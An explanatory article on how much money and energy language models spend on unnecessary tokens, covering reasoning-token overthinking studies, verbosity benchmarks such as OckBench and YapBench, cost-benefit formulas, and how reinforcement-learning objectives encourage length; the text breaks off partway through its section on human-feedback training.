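# The Money and Energy Spent on Unnecessary Tokens in Language Models

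## Tokens, reasoning and what counts as superfluous

Large language models are programs that generate text in small units called tokens. Each token takes computation, which uses electricity, and usually adds to somebody's bill. Many answers are longer than the question needs. Since late 2024, much of the text has also been hidden from users, because "reasoning" models generate a long stretch of working before the answer. The money and energy spent on unnecessary tokens depend on how many tokens an answer could do without and how much each one uses. The amount per token can mostly be worked out from meters and price lists. The number of unnecessary tokens depends on what an answer needs, and researchers have judged this in several different ways.

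### Tokens and the generation loop

A token is often a word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's program for splitting text into tokens, gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which the program splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens to about 75 English words, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words for its Gemini models.

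These are rough figures, because models differ in how they split text into tokens. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in 2026, it changed the program that splits the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same text then came to between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, while the price per token stayed the same. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that one developer measured a higher ratio, 1.47, for technical documentation. Token counts are therefore cleanly comparable only within one model, and a model that uses 20% fewer tokens than a rival may have generated no less text.

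To generate text, a model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* works through a single step of this cycle. The course notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2023) write the cycle as a loop that samples a token *a* from the distribution P(*a* | *w*), where *w* is the text so far, and appends it to *w* until *w* ends in a special end-of-sequence token.

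The end-of-sequence token, or stop token, is an entry in the vocabulary, and the output ends when the loop draws it. Nothing in the loop checks whether the text already answers the question. Output length therefore depends on how likely training has made the stop token at each point. The mechanism can fail badly. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) report 870,000 output tokens for one model on an instruction-following test, compared with 48,000 for the version of the same model that reasons first. They suspect a missed stop token, endless repetition or a formatting failure, and they excluded the case from their averages.

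### Reasoning tokens and the visible answer

OpenAI introduced reasoning tokens with its o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison said the novelty was that these tokens do not appear in the response, yet OpenAI counts and bills them as output. The model generates both kinds of text in the same loop, first the reasoning tokens, in which it works on the problem, and then the visible answer. The term "output tokens" covers both.

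A reasoning model generates its reasoning before its answer, which *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) writes as π(*t*, *y* | *x*) = π(*t* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *t*), where *x* is the prompt, *t* the reasoning and *y* the visible answer. The last factor shows that the answer depends on the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore be worth paying for, because good reasoning makes a right answer more likely. The same dependence means that nobody can cut a reasoning step the way an editor cuts a sentence, because everything after it might have come out differently without it.

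A model can generate many reasoning tokens to produce a short answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample bill for 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The remaining 162, or roughly 120 words, are for the user to read. In an example from Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, 312 of 348 tokens are reasoning. These examples are illustrations from documentation and don't show averages, though OpenAI says a request usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's customers see either a summary of the reasoning or none of it, but they pay for all of it.

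Buyers have a few controls over token use. Some models let them switch off thinking mode, the setting in which a model generates reasoning tokens. The default can change without much notice. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the mode is on in Claude Sonnet 5 unless the request explicitly disables it. A buyer who moves a program from Sonnet 4.6 without changing it therefore starts paying for reasoning that the program did not use before.

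Reasoning effort is a setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that influences how much reasoning the model generates. Anthropic calls it soft guidance and doesn't promise a particular token count. An output cap is a hard limit on the reasoning and visible answer combined, and generation stops at the limit whether or not the remaining tokens are needed. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the visible answer begins, so the customer pays for the input and reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models.

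Most developers who build on these models pay under per-token pricing, with a fixed price for each input token, a usually higher price for each output token, and reasoning tokens charged at the output rate. The cost per task is the total bill for completing a task. OpenAI advises customers that a lower price per token does not necessarily lower this cost, since one model may generate far more tokens than another on the same task.

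### Superfluous tokens

An output token is superfluous if removing it would leave the result just as correct and useful. This doesn't depend on the length of the output, so a two-line reply may contain more superfluous tokens than a ten-page proof.

Superfluous tokens are easy to identify in some cases. OpenAI's example of a reasoning summary comes from a response to a question about the capital of France. The summary gives Paris in its first sentence, then continues for about sixty words, which cover whether to mention the city's history, art and culture and end with a plan to leave out extra fluff. The visible answer is one six-word sentence.

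Researchers can test how much of a model's reasoning was needed by cutting it short and checking whether the model still answers correctly. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its reasoning and split the text into steps at the line breaks. They then cut the reasoning off after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, each time appending a fixed phrase ("Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem") that made the model commit to a final answer. The earliest cut that yields the correct answer, at step τ, marks how much reasoning was enough. The reasoning between τ and the last step, *N*, is overthinking, which comes in two forms.

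In verbose overthinking, the answer at *N* is still correct. For example, a model asked for 17 × 6 works out 102. Before giving that answer, it checks it twice, first as 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 and then as 20 × 6 − 3 × 6, which adds to the bill without changing the answer.

In harmful overthinking, the answer at *N* is wrong. Caldarella and colleagues reproduce a real case in which a model reached the correct angle, 65°, but kept reasoning. It then wrote that 2*x* = 180° − 157° = 23° and gave *x* = 61° as its final answer, although that equation gives *x* = 11.5°. Removing these extra tokens would have saved money and improved the result. A count of wasted tokens doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the answer stays correct, so it misses the greater harm, which is the wrong answer.

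The point at which overthinking begins depends on how it is measured. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first step at which the model's trial answer matches its own final answer, and by that measure 41–52% of reasoning tokens came afterwards. This method needs no answer key, but if a model settles early on a wrong answer, it counts all later reasoning as waste, even though the problem called for more or better reasoning.

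A single correct trial answer may also be luck. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) therefore generates answers repeatedly from each cut, records the fraction that are right, and chooses the earliest cut with the highest fraction. Suppose that in a trace of twelve steps the model answers correctly 40% of the time after step 3, and 90% of the time from step 8 onwards. One trial at step 3 has a 40% chance of being right and so marking the nine remaining steps as overthinking. Repeated trials would mark only the last four. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* uses the first verified answer as its boundary, but "without assuming that every subsequent token is redundant", which seems suitably cautious.

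If the reasoning never reaches the correct answer, Caldarella and colleagues set the sufficient length equal to the full length, so a failed attempt counts as containing no waste. If the counterfactual is taken literally, the whole attempt is waste, because deleting it would leave an already wrong answer no worse. On hard problems, where many attempts fail, the choice between these conventions could change the total a great deal. This kind of measurement also misses padding within needed steps. The team counts steps rather than tokens, partly to keep wordiness from distorting the count, so a needed step written at three times the necessary length still counts as one needed step.

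### Checks that find nothing, and readers who differ

Much of what looks superfluous in a finished trace is checking. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) counts a self-check as effective only when it correctly identifies an earlier error. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it relies on hindsight. A check that finds no error can still be worth doing, just as a fire inspection can be worthwhile when it finds no fault.

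Whether a check was worth running depends on the odds beforehand. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong before the check, *r* the chance that the check repairs a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that it spoils a right one. The check then raises the probability of a correct result by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*q*. Suppose it takes 200 tokens, with *p* = 5%, *r* = 80% and *q* = 1%. The gain is 4% − 0.95%, or about 3 percentage points, so the check is worth running if a right answer is worth at least 6,600 tokens or so more than a wrong one, as it surely is for a line of code in a payroll system. Yet 19 of every 20 such checks go over an answer that was already right, and an observer with the answer key would label nearly all of them superfluous. If *q* is 5% instead, the check makes a correct result less likely, so it isn't worth running even if tokens are free.

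The numbers are invented, but the published arguments depend on the same quantities. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites evidence that confirmatory re-checking rarely catches errors, which implies that *p* times *r* is small. Its remedy still tries to preserve the reflection that does correct errors. By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that a model which abandons an answer, explores alternatives and returns to it has better grounds for that answer, much as if two independent calculations had agreed. It uses the term over-verification only for checking that continues after confidence is adequate. How much confidence is adequate depends on the stakes, which the trace does not record.

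A fairer test applies the counterfactual to a habit instead of a single trace, by preventing a model from making a certain kind of check over thousands of questions and seeing whether accuracy falls. If accuracy holds, the checks were superfluous as a class, even if a few of them caught something. The number of superfluous tokens counted in hindsight will normally exceed the number that could be saved in practice, because a stopping rule in actual use has no access to the correct answers. Caldarella and colleagues say the same of their own best stopping point, which they describe as an oracle that nobody could deploy.

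Whether tokens in the visible answer are useful depends on who is reading. Asked for a 15% tip on a $40 meal, a model could reply "$6". It could also explain that 10% is $4 and half of that is $2. A diner in a hurry doesn't need the explanation. A child learning percentages needs it more than the answer, and someone who doubts the answer can use it to check. Both replies are correct, so checking them against an answer key doesn't show which tokens to remove. Much of the work that people give to language models has no answer key. Caldarella and colleagues restrict their conclusions to problems with verifiable answers and note that a program, for instance, can be partly right or can improve through later debugging. Any estimate of padding in ordinary answers therefore assumes a particular reader, whether stated or not.

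### The cost of waste

Once there is a count of superfluous tokens, however rough, the rest is multiplication:

**cost of waste = number of superfluous tokens × cost of each**

The waste can be measured in joules of energy, grams of carbon dioxide or dollars. The figure per token has to be an average, because the energy used for one more token varies with the amount of text before it and the number of other requests the hardware is serving. If 500 of the 1,186 tokens in OpenAI's sample bill were superfluous, the waste would be 500 times the average energy, emissions or price per token, and a shorter trace would reduce all three.

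The second factor can change in one unit but not in another. If a provider halves its price per token and a new version of its model generates twice as many superfluous tokens on the same hardware, the buyer's waste in dollars stays the same, but the waste in joules roughly doubles. Moving the work from a coal-fired grid to one that runs on hydropower can steeply cut carbon dioxide emissions without changing the energy used or the price. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another thousand tokens, but generating them still takes electricity.

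The cost of generating the same text can vary widely. Wani and colleagues ran six models with freely available weights on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and compared the cost with what cloud providers charge for the same models. The same workload was 2 to 26 times cheaper on the owned server. They work for Lenovo, which sells such servers, and they assumed enough work to keep the machine busy for five years. Each token costs more on a server that is often idle. Part of the gap comes from the prices cloud providers set and is unrelated to the electricity used per token.

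## How much of a model's reasoning is unnecessary

Researchers began to count unnecessary reasoning within months of o1's release. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) examined two early models whose reasoning anyone could read, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B-Preview generated 901 tokens when asked for the sum of 2 and 3, although the first 39 already contained the answer. In the other 862, the model reached the same answer twelve more times, including by counting objects and by using binary and Roman numerals.

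To measure this on a larger scale, the team had another model split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. The problems came from three sets, ranging from elementary-school sums to competition maths. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens. The models produced more solutions for easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of the competition set and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its responses got longer as difficulty rose.

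Chen and colleagues turned these counts into a score:

**outcome efficiency = average over all problems of σ × (tokens up to the first correct answer ÷ total tokens)**

Here σ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum 2 + 3 scores 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. The two models averaged between 42% and 52% on the three sets. Failed problems score zero, so the shortfall from 100% isn't all waste. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that gives one solution and stops, scores 75% on the competition set because it gets 75% of the problems right. Dividing each score by the model's accuracy roughly corrects for this. After that correction, 44–57% of the tokens on the average solved problem come after the first correct answer.

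The same responses contain less waste if a second method counts as useful. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy, and counted the tokens in every solution that introduced a new strategy. By that measure, 62–71% of the tokens were useful, so the waste falls from about half to about a third. They also noticed that the second solution often repeats the method of the first, while the third uses a different one. A rule that allowed one check and then stopped would therefore often keep the less informative check.

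### Where the excess begins

Later work mostly looks for the point in a trace where the useful part ends. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, use a ratio:

**ratio of the first correct step = position of the first step that contains the correct answer ÷ total number of steps**

They split each response at its line breaks, so a response of 20 steps whose answer first appears at step 8 has a ratio of 0.4. In one of their examples, the model derives the answer within 500 tokens and then generates 452 more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all three models they tested continued past the answer in over half of the samples. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, did not do substantially better than a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A response counts towards the "over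 half" even if its ratio is 0.95 and the last step only restates the result, so the figure shows how common the excess is but gives little idea of its size.

Caldarella and colleagues get larger numbers, partly because they don't wait for the model to write its answer down. Their procedure cuts the trace at each step and forces an answer, so it can show that a model was able to answer before it had written anything. The overrun is the total number of steps minus the number that sufficed. Qwen3 averaged 125.5 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where 28.9 would have sufficed. On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, it averaged 372.5 steps where 29.9 would have sufficed. The overrun was therefore 77% of its steps on GPQA and 92% on AIME. For a second model, InternS1, it was 83% and 72%. The AIME percentages in the paper don't correspond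 to whole numbers of problems in one run of the exam, so they may come from repeated runs or a subset and are best treated as rough.

The paper claims that stopping at τ would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. This gain of 22.1 points equals the rate of harmful overthinking, which is the share of questions on which some cut gave the right answer and the full trace gave a wrong one. Some of those early answers may have been luck, because GPQA is multiple choice and a model that switches among four options over 125 steps has many chances to name the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests on questions with images it affected 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form ones. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the free-form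 questions may also be harder.

A more direct way to see what extra reasoning does is to vary its length. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two models reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, the software appended the word "Wait" to keep it going, and at the limit it closed the reasoning and forced an answer. The team then looked for flip events, in which the answer changes between one budget and the next. A positive flip goes from wrong to right and a negative flip from right to wrong:

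**flip ratio = negative flips ÷ positive flips**

At values above 1, further reasoning does more harm than good. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000. Its accuracy fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

The drop in accuracy is smaller than it looks, since one problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points. A more serious problem is that the flip counts contradict the accuracy figures. The paper says negative flips (correct answers that become wrong) start to outnumber positive ones at a budget of about 7,000 tokens. Accuracy should then fall from that point, but the paper shows it rising until 12,000. The evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on average. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, while going from 8,000 to 12,000 added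 2.0. Longer reasoning does harm some individual answers. Zhou and colleagues read 80 negative flips and judged that in 67.5% of them the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

With returns like these, the boundary between useful and superfluous reasoning depends on how much a small gain is worth. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* starts from the length of the output, but it counts as overthinking the use of computation on thought tokens that bring marginal or no improvement in performance. This is a definition by utility, and it needs some rate of exchange between accuracy and tokens. Zhou and colleagues supply one:

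**U(*t*) = accuracy at budget *t* − λ × *t* ÷ *t*max**

The largest budget, *t*max, is 16,000 tokens, and λ sets how heavily computation counts against accuracy. At λ = 0.5, another 2,000 tokens must add at least 6.25 points of accuracy to be worthwhile. On AIME, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens easily meets that threshold. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 adds only 3.7 points, so those tokens count as excess even though they make the model more accurate. (Zhou and colleagues place the best budget at about 6,000, but their accuracy figures don't support this.) At λ = 0, no tokens count as excess until accuracy peaks. A measure of this kind doesn't require finding the first correct step in any particular trace, but someone has to choose λ.

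### Why a small model can write more

Equally accurate models can also produce outputs of very different lengths, which suggests that the longer outputs contain text the models could do without. *OckBench* (Du, Kang et al., 2025) tests this with 200 questions in maths, programming and science. In results updated in 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort got 82.5% right and averaged 83,600 output tokens, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0% right and averaged 3,200. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1.5 points of Opus 4.6 with about a quarter of the tokens. Opus 4.7 splits the same text into at least as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so the amount of text probably fell even more.

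In the Qwen3.5 family, a small model wrote more than a large one and was less accurate. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the questions right. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The gap was widest in maths, where the small model averaged 200,300 tokens and got 9% right, while the large one averaged 35,800 tokens and got 57% right. In science, the small model got half the questions right and used three times as many tokens as the large one.

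These figures by subject suggest that failure is the main reason. Suppose a model keeps making attempts until one succeeds, and can recognise success. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the model needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is 1.25 when *p* is 80% and 5 when *p* is 20%. The weaker model, with the 20% rate, therefore writes four times as much even if each attempt is the same length. In practice it is also worse at recognising a right answer, so it may abandon one and carry on. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) similarly found that early reasoning models working on difficult maths switched approach more often in responses that turned out wrong, using words such as "alternatively", and dropped promising lines too soon. The paper calls this underthinking. A very long trace can therefore contain too little work on any one idea, and only making it shorter would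 not fix that.

Two features of the test probably widen the gap. Du and colleagues chose questions on which models varied most in length, so the ratio is likely to be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. They also ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next token, and this can make a model get stuck repeating itself. Length does not fall steadily as models get larger. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters averaged 23,600 tokens, fewer than the largest one, though it got only 53.5% of the questions right.

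The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. The first-correct-step measures count no waste in failed traces, so they would miss much of what it generated. Du and colleagues count everything and call the result an "overthinking tax", which they say can make a small model more expensive than a large one. At list prices, the 200 questions cost $3.50 on the small model and $12.30 on the large one, or about 8 cents and 9 cents per correct answer. The small model was still slightly cheaper by that measure, but extra length and extra errors together used up nearly all of its price advantage.

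### What extra reasoning buys

All of this leaves a buyer with a practical choice, which is whether to turn reasoning on for a given kind of work. Wani and colleagues propose a Token Economy Score for it:

**Token Economy Score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (output tokens with reasoning ÷ output tokens without)**

The score is the gain in percentage points divided by the token multiplier. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 questions that mostly test knowledge, the published scores imply that medium effort used roughly 3.4 times as many tokens as the version without reasoning and gained about 4.5 points, for a score of 4.5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.3. The highest effort used about 20 times as many tokens and gained about 6 points, which lowers the score to 0.3. Medium effort therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain with about a sixth of the tokens.

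Across seven tests, the mean score was highest on AIME 2025. It was also above 1 on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The scores were low on MMLU-Pro and the hardest subset of GPQA, and only slightly positive on HLE, a set of expert-level questions. Wani and colleagues attribute this pattern to the structure of the tasks. In their account, reasoning helps when each step constrains the next, as in a proof or a program, but helps little when the task is mainly to recall a fact, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

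The explanation is plausible, but the categories look partly fitted to the results. Wani and colleagues list instruction following as a separate kind of task when they describe the tests, but their conclusion groups IFBench, an instruction-following test, with the sequential tasks, where its good score supports the theory. A simpler explanation would be that reasoning helps where a model does badly without it and can do better. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) shows how much the room for improvement can vary. Models that did no reasoning scored between 81% and 97% on its simple questions, which left most of them only a few points to gain, and between 4% and 32% on its harder questions.

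The results for reasoning effort are easier to interpret, because they compare settings of one model. Wani and colleagues give the change in accuracy and a marginal score for each step up in effort. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in tokens:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to extra high | +0.3 points | 1.7× |
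| GPT-5.5, HLE | high to extra high | +1.3 points | 1.7× |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to extra high | +1.5 points | 5.9× |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to extra high | +2.3 points | 2.3× |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to extra high | −0.5 points | 3.3× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to maximum | −1.7 points | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, HLE | high to maximum | +2.4 points | 1.6× |

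The two drops in accuracy are weak evidence that maximum effort does harm. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points is about three questions. The evidence that the gains are small is stronger, because they were small in every model family that Wani and colleagues tested at several effort levels. Du and colleagues found a somewhat better return on their own questions, where GPT-5.5 rose from 86% at medium effort to 90% at extra-high effort while using 2.8 times as many tokens. Those four points might be worth the extra tokens to an engineer checking a bridge design.

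Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as the break-even point, where each percentage point of accuracy gained is worth one unit of token multiplier, though they say users can adjust this convention. It is a poor guide to value because the same score can correspond to very different costs. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy by five points and multiplies the tokens by five, for a score of exactly 1. If the answer without reasoning takes 100 tokens, reasoning adds 400 per question. It yields one more right answer in every 20 questions, so each additional right answer takes 8,000 extra tokens, or 8 cents at $10 per million tokens. If the answer without reasoning takes 10,000 tokens, each additional right answer takes 800,000 extra tokens, or $8.

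The formula also gives odd results in some cases. A model that gains half a point with no extra tokens scores 0.5, which the convention classes as marginal. When reasoning lowers accuracy, using more tokens improves the score. A loss of two points at twice the tokens gives −1, while the same loss at twenty times the tokens gives −0.1.

OckBench weighs tokens against accuracy differently, and it can be stricter or more lenient than the Token Economy Score. Its score is accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + *T* ÷ 10,000), where *T* is the average number of output tokens. If a model goes from 20,000 tokens to 40,000, its accuracy must rise by 5.1 points to break even on OckBench, but by only 2 under the Token Economy Score. If it goes from 1,000 to 20,000, its accuracy must rise by 10 points on OckBench and 20 under the Token Economy Score. Du and colleagues say their rate isn't economically optimal. A buyer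 would do better to work out the extra tokens per additional right answer, as in the example above, and compare their price with what a right answer is worth.

### Why training leaves the excess

Developers train models to produce long reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates several responses to a problem, and the program gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable. In this basic form, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 500 tokens or 5,000.

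When the reward does not penalise length, training will tend to favour any check that repairs even slightly more answers than it spoils, whether it takes 20 tokens or 2,000. Such a check increases the expected reward, and the earlier formula, *pr* − (1 − *p*)*q*, has no term for its length. A model can then carry the habit of checking over to easy problems, where there are few errors left to repair. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the easiest problems had the most repeated solutions. Human raters' preference for long answers also encourages length, but mainly in the visible answer.

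Some training objectives lengthen wrong responses in particular. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares each response with others in a group of responses to the same problem. A response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The original GRPO objective then divides each response's advantage equally among its tokens.

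Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, pointed out that dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by its length favours long wrong answers over short ones. Each token gets a penalty of 0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 in one of 10,000, so training discourages each step of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the credit.

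That bias could help explain the very long failed attempts on OckBench, though OckBench doesn't include information about how developers trained the models. Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length, and so removes the weaker penalty for long failures. It still gives a correct answer of 5,000 tokens the same reward as one of 500, so a developer who wants to favor the shorter answer also has to penalize length.

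### Stopping without the answer key

The main objection to the first-correct-step figures is that finding that step requires the answer key. The figures are therefore upper limits on the share of tokens that could be avoided, and the actual share depends on how well a stopping rule can work without the key.

Caldarella and colleagues tested one such rule. They had models give a trial answer after each reasoning step, and ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps in a row. Across their tests with images, the full traces averaged 17.2 steps and 66.5% accuracy. Stopping after five unchanged answers cut the number of steps by 48%, to 8.9, and lowered accuracy to 64.3%. Stopping after two cut it by 70%, to 5.1, and lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

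The same rule would probably save less on hard maths. On two of the six image tests, the models came within about two points of their usual accuracy with no reasoning at all, so they had little accuracy to lose by stopping early. Counting reasoning steps also leaves out the computation each trial answer takes.

Zhou and colleagues tried a rule based on signs of trouble, such as words like "wait" and "actually" or repeated changes of answer. They report that it achieved 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. At the setting that caught 80% of the negative flips, roughly one warning in four was false. Because figures elsewhere in the paper contradict each other, another team needs to confirm the 40% saving.

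Huang and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model can stop earlier without losing accuracy. Their method explores several continuations at once and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average probability, without using the correct answer. On 100 maths problems, keeping four candidates reduced the average response from 3,419 tokens under ordinary sampling to 2,609, a 24% reduction, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. The model could evidently reach the answer with less reasoning. But the search also generates candidates that it later discards, so a shorter response doesn't mean less computation. Huang and colleagues then train models to produce the shorter reasoning directly.

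By hindsight measures, about half to nine-tenths of reasoning comes after the model has done enough to answer correctly, at least on problems with checkable answers. When the correct answer isn't known in advance, the avoidable share looks more like a quarter to a half, and cutting at the upper end of that range lowers accuracy by a couple of points. On hard problems a quarter is the safer estimate, but it rests on one small test whose method used extra computation to find the savings.

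## Padding in the visible answer and the training that rewards it

Cutting the reasoning would still leave a good deal of unnecessary text in the visible answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reproduces DeepSeek-V3.2's answer to a question about who discovered penicillin. The answer runs to nearly 400 words and names Alexander Fleming within the first 20. It opens by calling the question excellent and restates it as a sentence. Then it covers the mould, the experiment on mice and the Nobel Prize, and ends with a summary. Other common kinds of padding are repeated caveats and offers of more help.

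Padding can also add errors. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury. It then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though it gave the diameters as 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

### How much of an answer is the answer

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, factual questions from five datasets. The datasets come with reference answers, mostly written by people. On questions taken from Google searches, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 142 and Llama-3.1-8B's 535.

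The team then read 300 responses and drew up six categories of content. Two of the authors labelled another 500 responses, marking which stretches of text belonged to which category:

| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---:|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | A remark about American recipes, after a question about who discovered America | 18% |
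| Explanation | The steps of adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational additions | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant text | A closing summary | about 2% |

(The last share is what remains after subtracting the others.)

Some of the irrelevant text is probably a malfunction. On one dataset, the reference answers averaged four tokens, but Phi-3-mini's responses averaged 1,672 tokens under a limit of 2,000, so many of them must have reached the limit or come close to it. It looks like the model failed to generate the stop token. Excluding the irrelevant text raises the minimal answer's share to about half.

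Even that may understate the padding. Mistral-7B's responses were more than five times as long as the reference answers on four of the five datasets, yet the annotators classed most of its text as minimal answer. They seem to have allowed a minimal answer to be much longer than the people who wrote the references did. They also disagreed most over redundant text, which was often mixed in with the answer.

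About 19% of the responses did not begin with the minimal answer, usually because they opened with pleasantries. A cap on output length can therefore cut off the answer and leave the padding.

### YapBench

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, from 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty, such as "help" or "42", and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt the team wrote the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient, and then measured the excess in characters:

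**YapScore = length of the response − length of the shortest sufficient answer** (or zero, if the response is shorter)

For "Who wrote 1984?" the shortest sufficient answer is "George Orwell", at 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, which he published in 1949." has 53 characters, so it scores 40 for the extra characters. The YapIndex is the average of a model's median scores in the three categories. Counting characters avoids the problem that models split text into tokens differently.

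The leaderboard has 76 entries, some of them the same model with thinking mode on and off. These are some of the scores, all for models available by the end of 2025:

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear prompts | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
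| Grok 4 | 126 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

A model in the middle of the leaderboard has an index of about 274 characters, or roughly 60 to 70 tokens. That is a lot compared with a one-word answer but very little compared with the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may generate first. Thinking mode made almost no difference to the visible answers of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but it halved DeepSeek-V3.2's index and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

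GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, did best, and Borisov and colleagues report a mild tendency for newer models to be wordier. The correlation with release date is only 0.21 across 57 models, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation and the trend could easily be chance. The differences between models are much clearer. GPT-5 adds almost nothing when asked for a fact but a good deal when the prompt is unclear, while Grok 4 does well on code and badly on facts. Developers can evidently train a capable model to be brief, at least on some kinds of request.

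YapBench counts everything beyond the shortest answer as excess, which is sometimes too strict. Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the largest desert and explained that lack of rain or snow, not heat, defines a desert. Borisov and colleagues list this answer as a verbosity failure, but a reader who expected the Sahara would need the explanation. They also chose prompts that suit short answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how much padding occurs in typical daily use.

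### From raters' choices to longer answers

Much of this length probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on work that no program can check. It starts with a model that already follows instructions. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response a score *R*, and the scores imply a probability:

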